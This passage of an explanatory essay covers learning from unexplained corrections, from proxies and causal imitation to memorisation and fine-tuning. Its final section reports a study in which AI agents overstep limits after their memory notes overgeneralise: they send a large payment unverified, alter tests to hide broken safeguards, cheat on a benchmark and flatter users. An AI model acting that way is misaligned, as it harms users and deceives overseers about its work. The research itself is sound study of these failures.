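The remainder is the part of the flooding that does not vary with the tide. Substituting the second line into the first gives A = (β + γδ)T + γ · remainder + noise. A model that sees only T therefore learns the weight

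β + γδ

The router's weight on the tide is β + γδ, where β is the tide's true weight, γ is the effect of the water on the driver, and δ is the slope of the water on the tide. On River Street β is 0, γ is 1 and δ is 0.8, so the router gives the tide a weight of 0.8 although drivers ignore it. A neural network doesn't follow the formula exactly, but training pushes it to use the tide for the same reason.

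The value 0.8 correctly predicts what drivers will do, but it becomes wrong when δ changes and the router keeps the old weight. Suppose the city builds a tide gate, and in the same year a drain collapses, so the street now floods after rain. It still floods on 20% of mornings, but the flooding no longer depends on the tide.

| Rule | Average cost while floods follow the tide | Average cost after the link breaks |
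|---|---|---|
| The driver, who sees the water | 2 | 2 |
| Detour at high tide | 2.5 | 11.5 |
| Check the street at high tide, otherwise use River Street | 2.25 | 9.75 |
| Check the street every morning | 3 | 3 |
| Always detour | 10 | 10 |

The 11.5 minutes come from two mistakes. The router still detours at every high tide, which adds 2.5 minutes on average, and it now drives into the water on one low-tide morning in five, which adds another 9. The router is relying on a *spurious correlation*, a link between a visible variable and the corrections that held in the training data but fails when conditions change.

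The company would not have found the problem with an ordinary test, in which developers usually set aside a random part of the log and check the model's predictions on it. The tide rule matches the driver's choice on 95% of mornings in both the training data and the part set aside, because both come from the years before the gate. After the link breaks, the rule matches on 65% of mornings, while a router that recommends River Street every day matches on 80%.

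### When a proxy is good enough

The company may still do better by keeping the tide table. Compared with always detouring, the tide rule saves 7.5 minutes a morning while the link holds and loses 1.5 after it breaks. Always detouring is better only if the company expects the link to be broken on more than five mornings in six. A more serious failure, such as a drowned van, could also make always detouring the better choice. The router can also use a proxy to decide when to check, rather than which way to go. Checking only at high tide takes less time than the plain tide rule in both columns, although it still misses the rain floods.

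How long a proxy lasts depends on why it goes with the hidden reason.

| Visible variable | Relation to the water | A change it survives | A change that breaks it | A test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High tide | Cause | New drivers or vans | A tide gate, or floods from rain | Compare mornings before and after work on the drains |
| Slow traffic on the next street | Effect | A new cause of flooding | Roadworks that slow traffic on a dry day | Check the predictions on days with roadworks |
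| Tuesday | Accident of the data | None that anyone could count on | Another three months of mornings | Try the rule on a different quarter |

A cause such as the tide works only as long as it still leads to flooding and no other cause becomes important. An effect such as slow traffic is often safer, since traffic slows whether the water came from the river or from rain. But an effect may appear too late for the decision, and the router's own choices may alter it. If the only traffic readings come from the company's vans, sending the vans over the hill removes the readings. An accidental correlate has no mechanism linking it to the flooding, but a flexible model may well use it, as with the day of the week if the log covers three months and most of the floods happened to fall on Tuesdays.

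All the tests in the table split the data by a condition that might matter, rather than at random, so someone has to guess the condition first. A driver's note that the street was flooded would rule out Tuesday immediately, but most logs don't contain notes like this.

### Causal confusion

A visible variable can also be an effect of the expert's own action. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a network that learns to drive from images of the road and the dashboard. A light on the dashboard comes on whenever the driver brakes. The light predicts the recorded braking well, so the network learns to brake when the light is on. When the network drives, the light stays off because nobody has braked, and the car doesn't stop for a pedestrian. An identical network whose images leave out the dashboard has to predict braking from the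 pedestrian instead, and it drives well.

*Causal confusion* is the mistake of treating something that accompanies the expert's action as its cause. A learner that makes this mistake does worse when given more information. De Haan and colleagues tested for this effect in two simple control tasks, MountainCar and Hopper, and three Atari games. They trained identical networks on the same demonstrations, but let one network see the expert's previous action, which in the games appeared as a small number on the screen. Experts tend to repeat their actions, so the previous action predicts the next one. Both kinds of network reached almost zero error on held-out demonstrations. When the networks performed the tasks themselves, the one with the extra information needed many more demonstrations to do as well as the other, or never did. In Pong, it predicted the expert's actions better than the other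 network but scored lower.

They found the same pattern in earlier results by Wang and co-workers, who trained networks to drive in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. A network that also received the car's past positions predicted the human driver's actions better than one that didn't, with a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 0.834 against 0.989. But when it drove, it covered about half the distance (145 against 269) and had nearly twice as many collisions (6.5 against 3.4).

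Their remedy is to train one network that can work with any of the 2ⁿ subsets of n input variables, then search for the right subset. The learner either tries some subsets in the environment and keeps those that earn high rewards, or asks the expert what to do in situations where different subsets lead to different actions. In MountainCar and Hopper, trying subsets closed most of the gap within tens of attempts. Trying subsets also worked in the Atari games, but asking the expert did not.

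The method assumes that the input separates into meaningful variables, and performance fell when the researchers deliberately mixed them. It also assumes that the expert's real reason is among those variables. Removing the brake light helps because the pedestrian is still visible in the image. If a router has no data on the water itself and the tide is removed from its inputs, it can only learn the average over wet and dry mornings. Removing variables that do not cause the expert's action is therefore sound for causal confusion, but it can make performance much worse when the cause is hidden.

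### Proxies in learned rewards

A proxy can do more damage when developers learn a reward from people's comparisons and then train a policy to maximize it. This training pushes the policy toward situations in which the proxy is high.

Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, tested this on three simulated robot tasks: reaching a target, feeding a patient with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a patient's arm. They generated behaviour of varying quality by adding random actions to a good policy, and used the true reward to label the better of two attempts. They then learned rewards from 52,326 of these comparisons, with inputs that included everything the true reward depends on. The learned rewards predicted new comparisons well, but the policies trained on those rewards mostly failed.

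| Task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Success after training on the learned reward | Success after training on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

Each learned reward scored its own failed policy higher than the good one, so poor policy training does not explain the gap. In the reaching task, the failed policy scored 45.0 and the good one 3.4. Under the failed policy, the robot folded its arm and spun, because fast joint movement was slightly correlated with high reward in the training data. In the feeding task, the learned reward used a relevant variable in the wrong form, taking the signed distance between spoon and mouth instead of the true distance. Nearly all the attempts had approached the mouth from the front, where both distances fall as the spoon gets closer. But the signed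 distance keeps falling once the spoon passes the mouth, so the robot moved the spoon towards the back of the patient's head.

Tien and colleagues then varied the conditions one at a time:

- *Distractor features.* In the reaching task, joint angles and speeds have no bearing on the true reward. The more of them the researchers removed from the input, the better the policy became. Removing distractors did not help with feeding, where the misleading variable was a relevant one.
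- *Noise.* They simulated people who choose partly at random, who give more weight to the end of an attempt, who skip pairs in which both attempts are bad, or who give the wrong answer 10% of the time. Policies became much worse while accuracy on new comparisons stayed high. For two of the four kinds of noise, accuracy was at least as good as with perfect answers.
- *Partial observability.* They hid the food from the reward model in the feeding task. Success fell from 97.3% to 4.0%, as the robot brought the spoon to the mouth and spilled the food on the way.

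The feeding result is the closest to the flooded street example. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99.0% of the time without seeing the food either, so the hidden information was needed for understanding the comparisons rather than for acting well. Without it, the learned reward put too much weight on the distance to the mouth and on joint movements unrelated to the task. The 97.3% is far above the 60.3% in the table, which suggests the results depend a good deal on the training set-up.

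The researchers tried to fix this with a form of penalty for leaving the kinds of situation that appear in the training data, but performance got worse because the policy exploited the penalty as well.

In *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024) built six small grid-world tasks, each with a known proxy. In some tasks, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples while the agent moves. In recordings where the agent walks to the goal and stops, still water is a sign of success, so a learned reward may favour standing still anywhere. In other tasks, the goal is in its usual place, or has its usual colour, in 90% of the training examples.

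Chen and colleagues' method ranks all the recordings by asking a person to compare them. It chooses each comparison according to how much the answer would reduce the model's uncertainty. This raised the average return from 8.7 to 17.7 in a task with lava to cross, but it hardly helped in a task about finding the right door. The researchers ran each method five times and describe the statistical evidence as not particularly strong. The differences came mainly from how many of the five runs settled on the proxy instead of the real goal, so the same method can learn either one on the same task.

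### Deciding from the causal graph

*Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022) gives a test for whether imitation can work. The test uses only the causal graph, so a company could run it before training a model to copy its drivers. The paper's example uses drone recordings of motorway traffic, which capture the cars' positions and speeds but not the brake lights that the human driver watches on the car in front. In a simple version with yes-or-no variables, the driver always acts correctly and scores 1. A learner that exactly reproduces the driver's behaviour given the positions and speeds scores 0.5, the same as chance.

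Their test, the *π-backdoor criterion*, works as follows:

1. Draw the graph, including the variables that the learner cannot see.
2. Delete every arrow that leaves the action.
3. Look for a set of visible variables that makes the action and the outcome independent in the remaining graph.

If such a set exists, the learner should copy how often the expert takes each action given those variables, and its results will match the expert's on average. Otherwise, no policy is guaranteed to match the expert in every world that fits the graph.

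In the River Street example, a path runs from the detour back to the water and on to the delivery time. The test fails because the tide is not on this path and so cannot block it. The test succeeds for the driver who avoids a former landlord, because the landlord has no arrow to the delivery time. A router that detours equally often therefore gets the same average time. A hidden reason is harmless under this criterion if it affects the expert's choice but not the result.

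A failed test is not always final, because the graph leaves out probabilities. If the street flooded at every high tide instead of 80% of them, the tide table would show exactly when it was flooded, but the graph's arrows would be the same. Zhang and colleagues show that such details of the data can sometimes make imitation possible even when the graph alone does not show that it is. *Causal Imitability Under Context-Specific Independence Relations* (2023) studies another exception, where variables are independent only in some situations. For example, as long as floods follow the tide, the street is always dry at low tide, so the router can copy the driver perfectly on those mornings.

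*Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2022) extends the criterion to a series of decisions. In one of its examples, a driver reacts to car horns that the learner cannot hear. The horns depend on the cars in front, behind and to the side. A learner with cameras facing all three ways can work out when a horn would sound and match the driver exactly. The cameras are legitimate proxies because together they show everything that causes the horn. Without the side camera, the learner scores 0.5 whatever it does.

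When the learner makes a series of decisions, Kumor and colleagues also have to consider what it will do later. A later decision can make an earlier mistake irrelevant, or it can depend on a correlation that existed only because the expert, who knew more, made the earlier decision.

The original methods were practical only for short tasks. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (Tagor, Li and Bareinboim, 2026) applies the criterion to a short window of recent steps and reuses the result throughout a long task. The paper tests this approach on simulated robots in mazes. A four-legged "ant" has to navigate without seeing which way it is facing, but it has a compass that the wind disturbs. The compass reading correlates with the expert's turns in the recordings, but the wind changes during use. A second robot, a humanoid, has a vibration sensor that earth tremors disturb. The causal methods leave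 these sensors out of the input.

The table gives success rates for plain copying and for SQIL, a reinforcement-learning method that rewards the learner for behaving like the expert.

| Maze | Expert | Copying, all inputs | Copying, sensor left out | SQIL, all inputs | SQIL, sensor left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, medium | 87.6% | 0% | 77.9% | 0% | 90.7% |
| Ant, large | 55.9% | 0% | 39.8% | 0% | 45.0% |
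| Humanoid, medium | 33.8% | 5.4% | 10.4% | 0.1% | 24.7% |
| Humanoid, large | 7.0% | 5.0% | 8.0% | 0% | 8.0% |

During training, while the wind was the same as in the recordings, learners with the compass did about as well as learners without it, and sometimes better. As with the tide, tests under the old conditions could not reveal the problem.

The ant can find its way without its compass because its position, joint angles and speeds contain enough information. Tagor and colleagues acknowledge that this task does not meet the full criterion, since the expert sees the ant's direction and the learner doesn't, so the good results are not guaranteed. Their method also assumes that hidden influences last for only a few steps and work in the same way throughout. Most importantly, someone has to supply the graph. If an engineer drew an arrow from the compass to the expert's decision, the learner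 would keep the compass and get the results in the "all inputs" columns.

*An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) describes conditions under which a learner can consistently outperform the expert by combining the causal graph with partial knowledge of what the reward depends on.

### Recovering the reason from what has happened so far

Some hidden reasons have effects that the model can observe while it is working. If the river is high, it may flood several streets on the morning's round, so a van's slow progress through the first is evidence about the rest. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, study tasks where the hidden fact stays the same for a whole episode, so a learner with a memory can gradually work it out.

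Memory alone is not enough. In the simplest task, one of five levers is correct for the whole episode, and the expert knows which one and usually pulls it. After each pull, the learner sees a signal marking the choice right or wrong, but the signal is sometimes mistaken. The experiment compared *off-policy* learning, which uses only recordings of the expert, with *on-policy* learning, in which the learner also practises and trains on the situations it gets into. Under many settings, the off-policy learner pulled a random lever and kept pulling it for 2,000 steps despite the signals, so it was right in one episode out of five. A small change in the settings could make the off-policy learner fail where it had succeeded. The on-policy learner matched the expert whenever the signal carried any information.

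This happens because the off-policy learner treats its own pulls as if the expert had made them. In the recordings, the expert makes every pull, so a pull is strong evidence of which lever is correct, but the learner's first pull is only a guess. Suppose the expert is right 90% of the time and the signal is inaccurate 40% of the time. After one random pull, the learner assigns that lever a 90% probability of being correct. A signal that the lever is wrong lowers this only to 86%, and pulling the same lever again raises it. A learner that doesn't count its own pulls as evidence starts at 20% and drops to 14% after the same signal, so it tries another lever.

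A router can make the same mistake. In the log, a detour around the first low street always means high water. If the router takes that detour by chance on a dry morning and treats it as the driver's decision, it will detour around every low street for the rest of the round. This mistake may also partly explain why past positions made the networks in Grand Theft Auto worse.

In simulated running tasks with a hidden target speed, Swamy and colleagues gave learners the last five steps as memory. Learners that simply copied the expert did worse with the memory than without it. A learner trained with DAgger, in which the expert says what to do in the situations the learner reaches by itself, kept its performance and eventually predicted the expert's actions better.

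The guarantees hold only if the hidden fact lasts and shows up in what the learner observes. A flood that affects one street for ten minutes gives the learner nothing useful to remember. Early mistakes must also be recoverable, because once a van is stuck in deep water there are no later decisions to improve. The learner also needs an expert to question or a place to practise. A company that has only its old logs has neither, so the results for off-policy learning give it no assurance.

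### Disturbances that the expert doesn't see either

The driver knows about the water that is hidden from the router, but other hidden variables affect what the driver does without the driver knowing or intending it. For example, a crosswind that pushes a van sideways for several seconds changes both the van's position, which is part of the model's input, and the movement that the log records as the driver's action. The log then shows a link between position and steering that is not part of the driver's skill.

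Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, separate the two. With S for the visible state, U for what only the expert sees, and W for the disturbance, the recorded action is

A = π(S, U) + W

where π is the expert's policy. The two need opposite treatment. The learner should find out as much as it can about U, because it is the reason for the action. It should remove W, because copying a gust of wind is no use. In their example, an airline's pricing experts know about holidays and events that the data leave out (U), while operating costs that they don't know about also move the final price (W).

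The tool for removing W is an *instrumental variable*. Shao (2025), in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, explains the idea with airline ticket sales. Prices and sales both rise during the holidays, so a naive model predicts that raising prices will sell more tickets. Fuel costs change prices but don't affect how many people want to fly, so an analyst can measure the effect of price on sales by looking only at the price changes that come from fuel. Zeng, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Confounded Causal Imitation Learning with Instrumental Variables*, list the three conditions an instrument must meet. It must be related to the variable whose effect is being measured, be independent of the hidden disturbance, and affect the result only through that variable.

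For imitation, Shao and colleagues use the past as the instrument. If a gust lasts fewer than k steps, what happened k steps ago is independent of the wind now, but it still helps to predict where the van is. They therefore look for a policy whose errors average zero for every such history:

E[A − π̂(history up to now) | history up to k steps ago] = 0

The method first trains a model to generate plausible recent events from the older history, then fits the policy to those events. The generated events do not include the real gust, so the policy cannot learn from it.

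The experiments compared the method with three others on ticket pricing and on simulated robots with a hidden target speed and added disturbances. Plain copying failed almost completely, with or without the history. A method that removed only the disturbance did much better, and the proposed method, which also uses the history to estimate U, did best. Its advantage in the ticket task nearly vanished as k grew to 20, because events 20 steps ago reveal little about the present.

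Instruments don't bring back the water. The best policy in this framework is still the expert's behaviour averaged over whatever the history leaves uncertain. The paper's bound on the imitation gap shows what remains. For a task of T steps it is

T²(cεν + 2δ)

Here ε is the fitting error, ν is the weakness of the instrument, c is the sensitivity to the disturbance, and δ is how far the history falls short of revealing U. More data can shrink ε, but the part with δ remains.

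The method assumes that the disturbance is added to the action and that its duration is known. Shao and colleagues say that the first assumption often fails in healthcare and that the second generally cannot be confirmed from data. When Zeng and colleagues tested methods designed for disturbances that affect two consecutive actions on a disturbance that affected three, the instrument was no longer independent of the disturbance, and performance dropped sharply. They propose a statistical test that picks out a valid instrument from the past states. In linear models with Gaussian noise, however, every candidate passes the test, including the invalid ones.

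### What the Amazon challenge rewarded

Amazon's 2021 routing challenge shows how well visible regularities can predict drivers' choices when the records lack the drivers' reasons. Amazon asked entrants to predict the order in which a driver would visit the stops on a new route. The shortest route is a poor prediction because drivers often depart from it.

The winners, William Cook, Stephan Held and Keld Helsgaun, relied heavily on the code Amazon gives each small delivery zone. Drivers usually finish one zone before starting the next, and tend to move on to a zone with a neighbouring code. The team turned such patterns into constraints and used a route-planning program to find a short route that broke as few of them as possible. The runners-up, Xiaotong Guo, Baichuan Mo and Qingyi Wang, also ordered the zones first and then the stops within each zone. They added smaller habits, such as starting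 with the stop that has more packages when travel times are similar.

The zone codes are probably a proxy for how the warehouse sorts packages and loads the van, which would make it awkward to jump between zones. The proxy is sensible as long as Amazon loads its vans the same way. If the loading changed, the codes might remain in the data when there was no longer a reason to follow them.

The score measured how far an entry's order of stops diverged from the driver's, with zero for an identical order. An entry that found a faster order would therefore have scored worse. Amazon did grade the past routes as high, medium or low in quality, so entrants could learn mainly from the better ones. But nobody drove the proposed routes, so the results show that the leading entries could predict drivers' routes well, but not whether they would deliver parcels sooner.

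## Memorising a correction, generalising it and applying it too widely

On 3 March a driver rejects River Street because it is under water. The *scope* of a correction is the set of situations in which it is warranted, which here means any street on any morning when water covers it. A router trained on this correction *memorises* it if it reproduces the detour for that one record but has no rule for new cases. It *generalises* if it detours wherever a street is flooded, and *overgeneralises* if it also detours where there is no flood.

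Three tests tell these outcomes apart.

| Test | Example | Memorised | Generalised | Overgeneralised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same case again | The record of 3 March | Detour | Detour | Detour |
| A new case with the same reason | Mill Lane on a morning when it is under water | Direct route | Detour | Detour |
| A similar-looking case without the reason | River Street on a dry morning | Direct route | Direct route | Detour |

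All three routers pass the first test, so a developer who checks only that the retrained model gets the corrected case right cannot tell whether it has memorised the correction, generalised it or applied it too widely.

The other two tests are harder to build when the reason for a correction is hidden. The log doesn't show which mornings were wet, so someone has to find that out before choosing the test cases. A router also can't reliably pass both tests until something in its input varies with the water.

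Researchers divide test cases for language models in the same way. *RLVF* (2024) describes tests of 100 pieces of verbal feedback on prompts where the feedback is relevant and prompts where it isn't. The paper's training method, C3PO, substantially reduced the use of feedback where it was irrelevant, with a minor loss where it was relevant.

### When memorising is right

Suppose a railway bridge on Station Road has 2.8 metres of headroom and the company's vans are 3 metres high. Nothing in the address predicts this, and the bridge will be just as low next year, so when a driver rejects a route along Station Road, the company should store an exception for that one street. If the router learned a general rule instead, it might start avoiding every street near the railway. The company should store the headroom with the exception, because a lower van would fit.

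An exception for a flood needs an expiry date. Suppose Mill Lane rarely floods but is under water today. If the delays are the same as on River Street, avoiding Mill Lane saves time only while the chance that it is still flooded exceeds one in six. If standing water has an even chance of lasting from one morning to the next, the chance that the road is still flooded is 50% tomorrow, 25% the day after and 12.5% on the third day. The router should keep the exception for two more mornings and then drop it.

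Without an expiry date the exception may never go away, because no driver will pass Mill Lane to report that it is dry.

Memorised material can also become useful later. In *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, Wu, Das and colleagues (2025) had a language model memorise invented pairs of names, such as a person and that person's mother, joined by a meaningless token. They used five relations, with 100 pairs for each. After 20 passes through the data, the model correctly answered 36% of ordinary questions about the pairs. Its accuracy rose to 76% after the researchers trained it for one pass on 50 of the pairs for each relation, using a single meaningful question format. In a test on the author relation, training on one pair in a meaningful format was enough to reach about 75% on new phrasings.

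A company could benefit in the same way if drivers had been pressing a "code 7" button whose meaning nobody recorded. A few later explanations might explain all the memorised cases, but only if the code meant the same thing every time. Drivers press an ordinary "reject" button for reasons as different as low bridges, floods and former landlords, so explaining a few rejections would not explain the rest.

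### Why unexplained corrections invite memorising

The loss floor of 0.72 bits on River Street applies when all 100 records have the same input. Real records also contain details such as the minute of departure, the number of parcels and the coordinates of the stops. These details have nothing to do with the water, but they make almost every record unique, so a flexible model can use them to tell the recorded mornings apart.

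The router first learns the shared pattern, which is a detour on 20% of mornings. After that, it can lower the training loss further only by tying each detour to the details of its own record. In effect, it learns that the van that left at 7:42 with 31 parcels went over the hill. A correction with a stated reason would give the router something better to learn than these details.

A router that has memorised its records does worse on new mornings than one that learned the average. Suppose it gives 99% probability to one route each morning and picks the detour on 20% of new mornings, regardless of the water. Its choice then matches the driver's on 68% of mornings, and its average loss is about 2.1 bits, although its loss on the training records is close to zero. A large gap between these two losses suggests that the model has memorised its records.

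Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *Reason to Rote*, watched a model go through these two stages. They trained small language models from scratch on 40,000 examples of four-digit addition, 5% of them labelled with a random wrong answer. By step 4,000 the model gave the correct sum for nearly all the mislabelled examples, although it had never seen those sums in training. After step 5,000 it began to give the wrong answers it had been shown. By the end it reproduced the wrong answers almost perfectly and still added new numbers correctly.

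Halfway through the model's four layers, the researchers could also read off the correct sum for about half of the mislabelled examples and the memorised answer for about a tenth. One layer later, the memorised answer had replaced the correct sum almost completely, so the model was still doing the addition and then overriding the result. In one example, it had memorised 6108 as the answer to 3536 + 4028, which is really 7564. A neuron that had responded strongly to sums in that range barely activated for this example but otherwise behaved much as before.

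In a second task, the model answered questions such as "Who is the crush of Adam's mentor?" It could have memorised a wrong answer without working out who the mentor was. But when the researchers removed the mentor's identity from the model's internal state, the model also became worse at recalling memorised wrong answers, because its memorisation had built on the general method.

This is reassuring about slips such as a wet thumb on the wrong button, since the model can store them without losing the general rule, but it is less reassuring about floods. Du and colleagues used small models and random errors at rates of 2%, 5% and 10%, and they note that generalisation eventually collapses as the rate rises. They also distinguish harmless memorisation from learning a spurious correlation, and corrections with a hidden reason can easily teach the model a spurious correlation, as the tide table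 did. Models do not always generalise first, either. In *grokking*, a model memorises its training data long before it finds the general rule.

A developer could stop training before the second stage. This would keep the model from learning the slips, but also from learning about the low bridge, because a single correct rejection of Station Road looks just like a single mistaken one. Du and colleagues cite Vitaly Feldman's theoretical argument that a model must memorise some single examples to do well on data with many rare cases. For a company with a few hundred known bridges, a separate table of exceptions is a simpler solution.

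### Fine-tuning on facts the model does not know

An expert's correction of a chatbot often contains a fact that is new to the chatbot. *Fine-tuning* is further training of a model that has already learned from a large body of text. Two papers from 2024 examined what happens when fine-tuning introduces new facts.

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) studied Google's PaLM 2 using questions about people, places and works. They first asked the model each question many times with different example prompts, and labelled a fact "unknown" if the model never answered correctly. They then fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size that contained different shares of unknown facts.

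The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Its accuracy on new questions peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the data, when it had learned most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones. At that point the unknown examples had done almost no harm. As the model went on to learn them, accuracy fell in a nearly straight line. The researchers fitted the equation

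accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3k − 8.3u

where accuracy is in per cent, k is the share of the training set made up of known facts the model has learned, and u is the corresponding share for unknown facts. If half the set is known and half unknown, a model that learns only the known half scores about 40.6%. Learning the other half as well lowers this to 36.4%.

The decline affected even the questions the model had originally answered most reliably. When all the training examples were unknown facts, accuracy on these questions fell from 95.6% at the best stopping point to 55.8% after full training. Stopping early or filtering out the unknown facts avoided most of the damage, but both also leave out the new information.

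Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, asked what a model does with questions it can't answer. They proposed that it learns a "blind guess", a single distribution of answers that minimises the total loss over all the unfamiliar training examples:

P_unf = argmin_P Σᵢ L(P, sᵢ)

Here sᵢ is the target for unfamiliar example i, and L is the loss. In ordinary supervised training, the best P gives each answer its frequency among the unfamiliar examples. As before, this averages over what the model can't see, but across every case it can't resolve instead of one street.

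To test this, they fine-tuned Llama 2 on multiple-choice questions with options A to D. In the training data, the answers to unfamiliar questions were half B and half C, while the answers to familiar questions were spread evenly across all four options. The less familiar a new question was, the closer the model's predictions came to an even split between B and C. On ordinary trivia questions, a model trained on correct answers to unfamiliar questions gave more wrong answers as new questions became less familiar.

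A model trained on answers that its inputs don't support therefore learns what kind of answer to give, and makes up the content. If reviewers replace a support chatbot's vague replies with precise details from customer files it can't access, it will tend to make up precise details about the next customer whose file it can't see. The invented references to earlier X-rays are similar. A router may learn to propose detours on every unfamiliar street if most of its training records for such streets are detours.

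Changing the training targets changes the model's blind guess. When Kang and colleagues replaced the answers to unfamiliar questions with "I don't know", the model gave that reply to new questions it couldn't answer. Another model was trained with the same number of these replies, but scattered at random over the training set instead, and it gave them no more often to unfamiliar questions than to familiar ones. The equivalent for a router would be to train it to ask the depot in cases it can't resolve.

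Rewards had the same influence in reinforcement learning. The model guessed when it received 2 points for a right answer and −3 for either a wrong answer or declining to answer, but it declined when doing so carried no penalty.

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, trained models on invented biographies and tracked their learning from the start. The models first learned general statistics, such as how common each birthplace was. Their performance then stayed flat for a period roughly proportional to the number of people, before they began to learn facts about individuals. As soon as they did, they also began to make overconfident predictions about people who were not in the training data.

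Fine-tuning on new people quickly damaged the models' stored knowledge of the old ones. Most of the loss came in the first few hundred steps, before the models had learned much about the new people. Mixing old biographies into the training data helped restore the lost knowledge but didn't prevent the initial drop. The experiments used small models and artificial facts, but the result suggests that a developer who trains on a new batch of corrections should include older records and check the model on cases nobody has corrected.

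### Corrections kept as notes

Many AI agents (language models that carry out tasks with tools) keep corrections as written notes and read them in later sessions. This avoids changing the model and lets people inspect and delete the notes, but an agent may still ignore them. In tests described in *TellOnce* (2026), coding agents using the memory system Mem0 violated 57.5% of the checks on preferences that applied to the task.

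An agent may also follow its notes where they don't apply. Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Trap*, study this problem in ordinary, well-meant interactions. They define three sets of situations:

- sc(H) contains the situations in which the lesson from the original interaction, H, is warranted.
- sc(m) contains those that the stated scope of the memory, m, covers.
- sc_π(m) contains those in which the agent, π, acts on the memory.

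An error in writing occurs when sc(m) includes situations outside sc(H). When the agent wrongly acts on a memory in situation x, it has followed a note that was too broad if x is in sc(m), and has applied the note beyond its scope while reading it if x is outside sc(m). A full transcript has the same scope as the interaction itself, so any wrong action based on a transcript is an error in reading.

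Suppose a driver reports that River Street is flooded this morning, and the agent writes the note "avoid River Street". If the agent then takes a detour on a dry morning, the error was in writing the note, which left out the flood. If the note mentions the flood and the agent still avoids the street when it is dry, the error is in reading the note. An agent that follows notes exactly makes no unnecessary detours with the full note, but with the shortened one it makes a detour every morning the street is dry, which is 80% of mornings.

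The main experiment concerned permission to act without asking. Agents carried out 20 small coding chores, such as deleting an old to-do file. When an agent asked for confirmation, the user gave one of six replies saying it needn't ask. The agent then finished the chore and wrote a note. There were 120 combinations of chore and reply per model.

The researchers then gave the note, or the transcript of the chore, to the same model in a new session with a simulated high-stakes task. In 200 tasks, looking around revealed a reason to consult the user first. In another 100, an optional check would have revealed a problem. A model rated the stakes out of ten, giving the chores a median of 2 and the later tasks a median of 9.

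Without memory, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 acted unsafely less than 1% of the time. With their own notes, the rates rose to 66–81% for Sonnet 4.6 and 35–58% for Opus 4.7, depending on the type of task. In one case, the user had told the agent to delete some test results without checking. The agent wrote in its notes that the user "does not want to be asked for confirmation before taking actions". With this note, it sent a payment run of about $1.2 million to an unverified account in all ten attempts, which it never did without the note.

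The notes came only from coding chores but affected everyday tasks just as much. The table gives the rates of unsafe action on everyday tasks where the agent should have consulted the user.

| Model | No memory | Transcript | Own note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 0.4% | 33.7% | 79.0% |
| Opus 4.7 | 0.6% | 22.6% | 57.6% |
| Sonnet 5 | 10.9% | 13.7% | 39.1% |
| Opus 4.8 | 1.3% | 17.0% | 16.1% |
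| Fable 5 | 1.3% | 2.9% | 4.8% |

The transcript column shows that agents overgeneralise even when the memory leaves nothing out. Notes usually made the overgeneralising worse, but not for Opus 4.8. For Sonnet 4.6, transcripts did about as much harm as notes when the task was to apply a batch of decisions the user had supposedly reviewed.

Liang and colleagues compared the scope of each note with the original instruction on a five-level scale, from permission for one action on one occasion to general permission for irreversible actions that affect others. Of 599 notes, 93.0% were broader than the instruction, by 2.05 levels on average. Narrow wording gave little protection, since notes at the three lower levels still led to unsafe actions 79.1% of the time, compared with 86.0% for the broadest. A company that checked only the text of the notes would therefore miss much of the problem.

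Similar errors appeared in other settings:

- *Speed.* Some users asked the agent to prioritise speed on one chore. Between 77% and 99% of each Claude model's notes turned this into a lasting goal, and only 32 of 575 tied it to that chore. These notes also led agents to skip checks.
- *Feedback.* Users who were upset asked for kindness. With the resulting notes, Sonnet 4.6 preferred the user's weaker poem to a better one in 55% of pairs, up from 21%. Other users complained that lax feedback had hurt them, and notes from those conversations led Opus 4.7 to find flaws in about 60% of sound arguments, up from about 1%.
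- *Software tests.* Agents repaired tests that had become outdated while the program was correct. They then faced correct tests that had detected a broken safeguard, such as a permission check that gave strangers administrator rights. Without memory, Sonnet 5 hid the fault by changing the test in 3% of attempts. With its notes from ten earlier repairs it did so in 82%, but with the transcripts in only 1%.

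Notes from the same kind of repairs raised Opus 4.8's cheating rate from 29% to 74% on ImpossibleBench, a set of programming tasks that an agent can pass only by cheating. Fable 5's rate rose only from 18% to 19%.

These figures don't measure how often such errors happen in real use, because the researchers scripted the first interactions and deliberately chose later tasks outside their scope. The agents also had one short memory that loaded automatically, while a deployed agent searches through many. Five of the six models were Claude. The sixth, OpenAI's GPT-5.6, wrote much narrower notes, and only 15% of its permission notes stated a standing rule, compared with 69–94% for the Claude models. Its notes still raised its rate of hiding broken safeguards from 36% to 96%.

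Other tests have found that memory systems lose conditions. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) audits two personal agents. One, OpenJarvis, kept the restrictions on only 4–11% of the stored proposals that had them. The other, Hermes, still held outdated values after a revision in 27–47% of cases. Deleting the old note may be safer than adding a newer one beside it, since *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) reports that an outdated memory can affect an agent's answer even when the agent recognises the update.

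### Storing the conditions of use

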